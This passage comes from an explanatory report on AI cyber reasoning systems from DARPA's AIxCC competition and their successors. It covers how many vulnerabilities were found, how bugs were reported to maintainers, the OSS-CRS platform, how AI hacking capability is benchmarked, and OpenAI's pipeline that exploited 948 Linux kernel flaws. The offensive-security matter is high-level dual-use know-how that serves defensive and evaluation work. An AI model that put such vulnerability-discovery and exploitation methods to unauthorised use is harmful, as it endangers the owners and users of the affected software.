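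Zhang and colleagues give a higher figure of 25 vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste gives a third figure, 27, in *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a security organisation that helped report the bugs to maintainers.

None of these sources explains the differences. DARPA later removed seven vulnerabilities from the planted total, which equals the gap between 18 and 25. Reclassifying those seven as real bugs would not explain the gap if, as is apparently the case, no system had found any of them.

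Further checking is a more likely reason. DARPA announced its figure about six weeks after the round began, when the work of confirming crashes had barely started. Woeste describes several later rounds of testing in which the teams and organisers worked together. The count also depends on whether two crashes are treated as the same bug, which was hard to decide even for the planted vulnerabilities.

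Every team found at least one zero-day, but the teams often found the same ones. FuzzingBrain's developers count six of the 28 vulnerabilities their system found as zero-days and the other 22 as planted. Other teams had also found four of the six zero-days.

### How zero-days differ from planted vulnerabilities as evidence

Someone who plants a bug decides how hard it is to find, and the bug can look artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention planted backdoors that contained the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and could be fixed just by deleting them. A model trained on many contest solutions might recognise such a bug by its style, which it could not do with a zero-day.

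The delta scans with no planted vulnerability also gave weaker hints about where to look. Their code changes ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million, all longer than any change with a planted vulnerability. Finding a real bug in one of them is more like reviewing a large update than checking a short, deliberately vulnerable edit.

Zero-days have a serious weakness as evidence, though. Nobody knows how many real bugs the projects contained, so there is no way to calculate what share the systems found. If a system reported nothing in a project, the project may have been sound or the system may have missed everything. Only the planted vulnerabilities allow a miss rate. (Even that distinction is slightly blurred, because a few of the 63 were real bugs that the organisers came across while preparing the challenges.)

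A new bug may also have been easy to find, because the organisers added some projects to OSS-Fuzz especially for the competition, and the first serious fuzzing of a project usually turns up many bugs. Woeste names six affected projects. Two of them, the monitoring system HertzBeat and a tool for converting health records, had no planted vulnerabilities. The other four were curl, Shadowsocks, Little CMS and Mongoose.

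Woeste's account also suggests that ordinary fuzzing was enough to find some of the bugs. Several projects had fixed bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs.

Of DARPA's 18 zero-days, 12 were in Java and six in C, although ordinary fuzzing did far better on planted bugs in C than in Java. The extra Java finds may reflect what language models add, or the Java code may simply have had more easy bugs left, since five of the seven full scans without planted bugs were of Java projects.

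### Reporting the bugs

The organisers at Kudu Dynamics coordinated the reports with OSTIF and the security company Ada Logics. Ada Logics tried to reproduce each crash before anyone contacted a maintainer. The maintainers then privately received the PoV, advice on a fix and, in several cases, a patch from one of the systems. The details stay secret until the project releases a fix or 90 days pass.

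Ada Logics reproduced all 27 issues on OSTIF's list, but not all of them were new security problems. OSS-Fuzz had already reported one, which the affected project hadn't yet fixed. Others weren't vulnerabilities by the affected project's own definition. Apache POI, for example, tells users in its documentation to expect any type of exception when they process a document, so a file that only causes an exception isn't a security bug there. Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 remained after these exclusions.

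A sanitizer can't make this distinction because it shows only that an error occurred. Whether the error matters depends on what the project promises its users and who can supply the input. Woeste suggests that a CRS should compare its findings with the project's documentation before reporting them. A language model would be well suited to this check, but the competition's scoring did not depend on it.

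Maintainers had good reason to want such filtering. The curl project closed its bug bounty programme in early 2026 after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The developers of the video software FFmpeg complained instead that Google sent them valid bug reports without patches.

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in October 2025 on daniel.haxx.se that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans. One curl challenge puzzled him because the organisers' website listed it with no vulnerabilities, and he wondered whether it was a mistake or a trick question. It was one of the eight delta scans meant only for finding real bugs. He also suspected that the systems had struggled with the number of other possible problems they turned up, since one commercial tool had recently sent curl more than 600.

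### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

All seven teams published their code in August 2025, as the rules required. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code more than half a year later and reported in *OSS-CRS* that hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. Most of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, and the paper presents their own remedy, but they include the team's own system, Atlantis, among the worst cases.

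One obstacle to using the systems on new projects was that the teams had written them for the competition's Azure setup, which the organisers shut down after the final. Atlantis, for example, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and it calls Azure directly to add machines, so someone who downloads the code can't just run it on a server.

Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team later released standalone versions that run on a single machine, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse had no local version when Chin and colleagues wrote.

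The teams had also duplicated each other's work by separately building software to track model spending, choose a model, apply a patch, rebuild the program and test the result. Each team would have to maintain its version as model providers and cloud services changed.

Researchers also could not separate a system's components. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, a researcher who wanted to combine them would have to rewrite one to work inside the other system. This also makes it hard to measure what a single component contributes.

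### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS is a platform for running cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). It accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, which gives it more than 1,000 possible targets. The user lists the systems to run in one configuration file, which also sets each system's share of processors and memory and its limit on language model spending.

To run a CRS, OSS-CRS first builds the CRS's tools, which it can reuse for every later project. It then compiles the target with any instrumentation the CRS needs and starts the search. All model calls pass through one gateway, which gives each CRS its own key and rejects further requests once the budget is spent.

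Each system puts its seeds, PoVs, patches and suspected bugs in a folder, and OSS-CRS copies them to a shared folder that the others can read. OSS-CRS names each file after a hash of its contents, so identical files appear only once. The systems don't communicate directly, and if one crashes, the others can continue with what it has already shared.

OSS-CRS keeps a snapshot of the compiled program. When a patcher proposes a change, the platform applies it to the snapshot, rebuilds only the affected parts and runs the usual checks, so the patcher needs no build code of its own.

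Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three bug finders to the platform as separate systems. Multilang took about three person-days to move, the C finder more than four, and the Java finder about one. They left out some backup fuzzers and the concolic engines, which had caused compatibility problems and contributed little in the final. They also added a patcher based on Claude Code, which took another day.

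### The first test on new projects

The researchers then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Some were new to fuzzing, while others had been fuzzed for years. The test used one machine with 32 processor cores, 16 of them for the bug finder. Each project had 24 hours and a $50 budget for language models.

Atlantis found ten new bugs, three of them serious. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet replied to the other six reports. Most of the bugs were memory errors in C, but some were faults in number conversion and in checking the structure of data. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it.

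The resources were tiny by the competition's standards. Running eight projects on 16 cores each for 24 hours takes about 3,100 core-hours, roughly a sixth of what Team Atlanta had planned for a single full scan. Model spending was at most $400 in total, or $40 per bug. Atlantis evidently keeps much of its ability to find bugs without a large cloud budget, at least on projects that still have bugs within reach.

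The test is much weaker evidence about the language models. Chin and colleagues also moved a plain libFuzzer to the platform but report no results for it on the same eight projects. They don't say how many of the ten bugs came from the newly fuzzed projects either. A run with the models switched off would have taken few resources and shown how much the models contributed, which the competition left unclear.

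### More finds in 2026

DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, with at most $10,000 per project. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and had received $830,000.

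That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. With a limit of $10,000 per project, a single team working on each of 30 or so projects could have earned only about $300,000. So either several teams often won money for the same project, or the limit didn't work as the article describes.

Woeste gives figures for three of the teams, which probably overlap with the 83.

| System | New vulnerabilities | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
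|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Atlantis's team, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| BugBuster | 22 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

FuzzingBrain's targets included Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, and the printing system CUPS. Team Atlanta's targets included U-Boot, which starts up many small devices, and the programming language PHP. Twelve of the vulnerabilities BugBuster found were in the Linux kernel and related software.

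These confirmations are better evidence of practical value than the competition scores, because maintainers with no stake in the result judged that the bugs were real. They had confirmed about two thirds of the reports from FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta. The rest may be wrong or unanswered. The figures exclude the false reports that people filtered out first and the time this took, and the teams kept changing their systems and using newer models, so the figures can't show how good the 2025 versions were.

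Such work has since grown in scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a pipeline that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in one run and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability would let an ordinary user of a machine gain greater control over it. The model calls cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

### Who uses the systems

OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool. It has also set up a group to work out how open-source projects can use such systems responsibly. The competition required systems to run without human involvement, but OSTIF plans to continue having people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

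Companies that run critical infrastructure, whose software the competition was meant to protect, have been slower to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't see how the systems would fit their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

The teams also had to change their systems for customers. Competition entries sent data to a scoring program, but customers need reports that people can read. Customers' software may also lack an OSS-Fuzz setup or source code. Trail of Bits is working with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices, whose built-in software usually comes only in compiled form, and built a new system for that work instead of adapting Buttercup.

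Staff at Trail of Bits argue that the open-source systems cost far less than searching for bugs with Anthropic's or OpenAI's products, where a company might spend $50,000 or more without noticing. The firm has an interest in saying so, and the comparison is imprecise because the finalists' free code still calls paid models, often from the same two companies. The saving comes mainly from limiting spending and using a fuzzer for part of the search.

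## What the combined systems show that testing a model alone does not

Tests of AI hacking ability usually give a model a fixed set of tasks and at most a few general tools, such as a command line. If the extra tools in the AIxCC systems made a large difference, such tests understate what a well-equipped team can do with a model.

### How developers test models

Developers often cite CyberGym, an academic benchmark from 2025, in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. It has 1,507 tasks, each based on a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz found in open-source software. In the standard version, an agent receives the unpatched source code and a short description of the vulnerability, and must write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The agent can read the code, write scripts and try its inputs on the unpatched program, but it isn't given a ready-made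 corpus, coverage data or fuzzing machines.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models solved under 20% of CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The benchmark therefore has little room left to show differences between the strongest models.

Even a perfect CyberGym score would cover only part of a CRS's work. The agent receives a description of the bug, so its task is like writing an input to trigger a possible bug that a CRS has already identified. In a full scan, a CRS first has to find the bug. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that no sanitizer would report, because fuzzers found all the bugs in it.

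Sheng and colleagues built a public leaderboard that compares language models on finding vulnerabilities from the AIxCC data and, unlike CyberGym, on patching them. But it ranks models, so a high rank doesn't show how much a different set of tools would add. The leaderboard may also become less reliable over time, because the AIxCC organisers have been releasing the challenges since the final and newer models may have trained on them.

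The security company ZeroPath tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities, using four combinations of prompts and tools. The model correctly identified between 25.1% and 28.5% of the vulnerabilities. It also raised at least one possibly false alarm on up to 60% of the functions, or about 40% with the most structured approach. Results varied widely between attempts with the same method. ZeroPath sells AI-based vulnerability scanning, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a plain model isn't enough.

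A model without tools can still find an important vulnerability. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan discovered a zero-day in the Linux kernel's network file-sharing code using only OpenAI's o3 API, with no agent framework. But Heelan was already auditing that code for vulnerabilities, so an expert had chosen the target and could judge the model's answer, whereas a CRS has to do both itself.

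### Many tries and a reliable check

A test that counts one answer per task can miss an ability that a CRS would use easily. Suppose a model writes a working crash input for a certain bug once in 50 tries, so its success rate p is 0.02. If the tries are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It would score 2% on a test that allowed only one try. The finalists' model queries cost about four cents each on average, so 100 tries of ten queries each would cost about $40.

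Running a model many times helps only if something can pick out the successful attempts. A sanitizer does this with almost no extra work. Without one, a person would have to read 100 answers to find the two or so that are right. In ZeroPath's test, more attempts would probably have uncovered more of the 435 vulnerabilities, because the results varied so much, but they would also have produced more false alarms.

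The formula is too optimistic when the model can't solve some of the bugs. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on half the bugs in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate on a single try is still 2%. After 100 tries at each bug, it would have solved 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% of all the bugs, while the formula gives 87%. A test with one try per bug can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds 2% of the time on every bug.

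Repeated attempts by the same model also tend to fail in the same way. In Team Atlanta's 2026 patching test, for example, the 145 bad patches were for only 34 vulnerabilities. The internet security company Cloudflare argues for using one model to find vulnerabilities and another to verify them, because a single model tends to analyze code the same way each time. Several finalists also switched between models, though partly to cope with outages and rate limits.

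When a cyber reasoning system gives the model feedback on which condition stopped its last input, the next try is more likely to succeed. If each try has a 2% chance of success, twenty independent tries have a 33% chance of at least one success. If feedback raises the success rate to 10% per try after the first ten, that chance rises to 72%.

CyberGym agents can also run their inputs, so they get some of this benefit. Tests where the model gives one answer and never runs anything understate what it can do the most.

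### What the final adds to the case

The competition's finalists found 22 planted vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed, which is some evidence that fuzzers and models achieve more together. A later test of CODE-AUGUR is a clearer example. Its fuzzer revealed 21 vulnerabilities in code that the agent had judged safe, but it needed the agent's assumptions as targets.

The scores also suggest that the system around a model affects performance. All seven teams could use models from the same companies, yet their scores ranged from 9.6 to 392.8, a factor of about 41. Testing the models alone would not have shown this difference.

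But most of that range comes from system failures and differences in patching, rather than in how well the systems found vulnerabilities. Without Lacrosse, which crashed early, discovery points in Zhang and colleagues' score breakdown range only from about 48 to 80, a factor of 1.7. The teams also chose different models and spent very different amounts on them. The total scores are therefore better evidence that poor engineering can waste a model's ability than that good engineering can greatly increase what a model achieves.

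A system that an outage stopped halfway through the round might have found more vulnerabilities if it had kept running, so its score is a lower bound on what its design could do. The combined total of 54 planted vulnerabilities found is a lower bound for the same reason.

### The missing comparison

Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in the laboratory. Nobody tested, during or after the final, whether the same models could find the same vulnerabilities without a fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues tested simple agents only on repairing vulnerabilities.

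| | Without a fuzzer | With a fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Without a language model | – | 34 of 63, in the laboratory |
| With a language model | Not measured | 54 of 63, by the seven finalists together |

The missing result could change what the 22 extra finds show about combining the tools. If a model with a command line had found all 22 by itself, pooling the separate results of the fuzzer and the model would have given 56 vulnerabilities, two more than the finalists found, and connecting the two tools would have gained nothing. If the model had found only ten of the 22, the other 12 would be good evidence that the combination can find vulnerabilities that neither part can find alone.

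Even the existing comparison is uneven, because it sets seven systems with large budgets against a single fuzzer.

The final also left out much of what an attacker has to do. Sheng and colleagues write the discovery task as a function

GeneratePOV(H, S) → (h, san, I)

where H is the set of harnesses and S is the source code. The system has to return one harness h, a sanitizer san and an input I that makes the sanitizer report an error. The organisers supplied both H and S. An attacker may have only the compiled program and would have to work out how to get input to the vulnerable code.

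The result is not a working attack either, although Sheng and colleagues call it a "binary exploit" in their summary of the tasks. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five complete attack chains that an unreleased model produced. One ran code on a victim's computer after a single click in Chrome, and another did so on Linux without any action by the victim. A high score in AIxCC or on CyberGym doesn't show whether a system could produce such a chain.

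### General coding agents

The 2026 tests described earlier suggest that a strong model needs less custom design. General coding agents correctly repaired most of the planted vulnerabilities, and Claude Code found more bugs than Atlantis.

The patching agents received a PoV for each vulnerability, and Claude Code could run its own inputs when searching, so these were not tests of a model alone. The results show that a general system can replace a specialised one, but not how the model would have done without tools.

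The distinction between a model and a system is also becoming less clear, because an agent with a command line can use many of the finalists' tools by itself. Anthropic describes how Claude searched for a vulnerability in GhostScript, which processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, but neither worked. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it then found a flaw in the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code, and checked whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere in the program.

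In most AIxCC systems, developers decided in advance when to run the fuzzer and when to call the model. In the GhostScript case, the model made that choice, and the fuzzer contributed nothing. If an evaluator gives an agent a command line but no fuzzer, or too little time to run one, the score will reflect those limits.

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems that need less human help. They still see a role for the older tools, because models continue to invent facts and give different answers to the same question.

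### Logic bugs

The finalists' methods depended on sanitizers, so bugs that sanitizers can't detect are a useful test of those methods' limits. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) studies such bugs. A logic bug breaks an invariant, which is a rule the program is supposed to follow. For a compression library, one invariant is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. If a bug changes one byte along the way, the program keeps running and AddressSanitizer reports nothing.

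*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers chose 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, with nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and the rest in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched source code and tried four methods, with three runs per bug. In the blind version it had to work out the invariant itself, while in the informed version the researchers supplied it.

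| Method | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The two methods that relied on reading and reasoning did far better than the two that added a conventional tool. This is nearly the opposite of what the AIxCC final seems to show, partly because the fuzzer had no sanitizer report to indicate when an input had triggered an error.

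A missing signal doesn't explain everything, though. Even when the researchers supplied the invariant, which the model could in principle have written into the program as a check for the fuzzer, fuzzing found only one bug. Turning a rule written in words into a working check may be hard, or the fuzzer may have had trouble reaching the faulty code. CODE-AUGUR succeeded with a similar idea, but mostly for memory errors that a sanitizer could also confirm.

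The invariant helped the reading methods a lot. With it, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, so the model's main difficulty was working out what the program should do, and more fuzzing machines would not help with that.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the gain could come from models having read about the bugs during training, so Anthropic also asked each model about all 21 without showing it the code.

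These scores still depend on an automatic check that someone looking for new bugs wouldn't have. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The grader ran each one on the program with and without the official patch, and counted the bug as found if the results differed for any input. In a new search there is no patched version to compare with, so a person would have to decide which inputs, if any, showed a real fault. The formula for repeated tries also applies here, with the official patch in place of the sanitizer. However, the researchers also used this approach to find previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and two other projects.

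Developers can sometimes write a partial check for logic bugs. In property-based testing, they state a rule that should hold for every input, and a program tests it on many generated examples. For the compression library, the rule would be that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original. Anthropic had an agent write such tests for popular Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas, and the agent reported hundreds of potential bugs. People then reviewed each one, because a test based on a wrong rule will also fail on correct code.

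### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's November 2026 search of the Linux kernel is a larger example of a combined system. According to OpenAI, scout and analyst agents look for vulnerabilities, and later stages validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. Theori's RoboDuck follows a similar order. None of the stages in OpenAI's system is named after fuzzing, though an agent could run a fuzzer.

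*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents wrote working exploits for all 948 vulnerabilities, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This is a much higher standard of proof than AIxCC's. A program can easily test whether an exploit has gained that control, and a successful exploit also shows that an attacker could do something useful with the bug, which a sanitizer does not show.

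The system identified 1,724 flaws, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), so it exploited 948, or 55%, of them. Some of the other 776 may be harmless or too difficult to exploit. More of them might have counted as successes if a proof of vulnerability (PoV) had been enough, as in AIxCC.

People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The exploits still took work, and Slashdot mentions at least ten previously unknown techniques.

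The kernel search shows what a staged system with a strong model can achieve, but not how much of the total of 948 is due to the stages and how much to the model. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, which fits Anthropic's results on logic bugs. To measure what the stages add, someone would have to give a single agent the same model and the same $1.2 million.

Other recent systems also do without fuzzing but still test their findings. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that looks for vulnerabilities by reading code and running tests, without fuzzing. The agent tries to confirm each suspected vulnerability in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before a patch goes to a person for review.

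In six months of scanning important software, Anthropic's models produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by October 2026. The company says its main limit is how many findings people can validate. As models get better at finding suspected bugs, the parts of a cyber reasoning system that confirm and sort them may become more valuable than the parts that search for them.

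### What evaluators could do

The right test depends on its purpose. Someone comparing two models can use a small, standard set of tools, which takes few resources and keeps other differences from affecting the result. Someone judging how dangerous a model could be should give it the best tools a capable attacker would have. For vulnerability discovery, these would include working builds with several sanitizers, a fuzzer with a good corpus, coverage data and a debugger, and the model would need enough time to use them all.

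Testing the same model with different levels of tool access would show how much the tools add. Mierczuk and colleagues made a similar comparison in 1Password's patching study, where models wrote a patch in one go, improved it with the help of an automatic validator, or explored the problem freely. The study's prompts and grading had problems, but other evaluators could reuse these three setups.

Evaluators should also report the number of tries, the model spending and the computing time with each score. A success rate of 87% could come from a model that usually succeeds on the first try, or from one that succeeds 2% of the time and had 100 tries. Reporting the rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries would distinguish the two and show whether more money would help, because the rate stops rising once only bugs the model can't solve are left. Evaluators should include the number of false reports with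 the score, since someone has to read them.

The missing AIxCC comparison would be inexpensive to run on the OSS-CRS platform, which already limits each system's processors and model spending. At the $50 per project that its developers allowed in their first test, running all 48 scored challenges without fuzzers would cost at most $2,400 in model calls. The same platform could run the fuzzer alone, the model alone, both separately, and both with shared seeds.

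The age of the data is a bigger problem, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. For their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed. For Claude Code, they had to use the closest release still available. Repeating the competition's conditions gets harder as companies retire the models of 2025. Evaluators could avoid testing models on bugs from their training data by planting a new set of vulnerabilities. For older bugs, they can at least ask a model about them without showing it the code, as Anthropic did.

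The AIxCC organisers collected logs mainly for live monitoring and scoring. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions also record intermediate results, the system's decisions and the state of its machines. For each missed bug, an evaluator could then see whether the system never reached the code, reached it without causing a crash, found a crash and discarded it, or had stopped running. Only the first two outcomes are very useful for judging how well the system finds vulnerabilities.

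They also suggest that organisers enter a simple cyber reasoning system of their own. It would face the same builds, deadlines and disk limits as the others. If it had kept running through the Wireshark challenge and beaten half the finalists, the organisers would have known during the round that reliability was deciding the ranking.

Future tests could cover more of the work. Zhang and colleagues propose challenges in which a system writes its own harnesses and handles unfamiliar build systems, and contests in which systems attack each other's patches. They also want separate tracks for small budgets and for open-weight models. Two finalists fine-tuned open-weight models for the competition, but only one used them in the final, so the results show very little about what someone without access to the commercial models could do.
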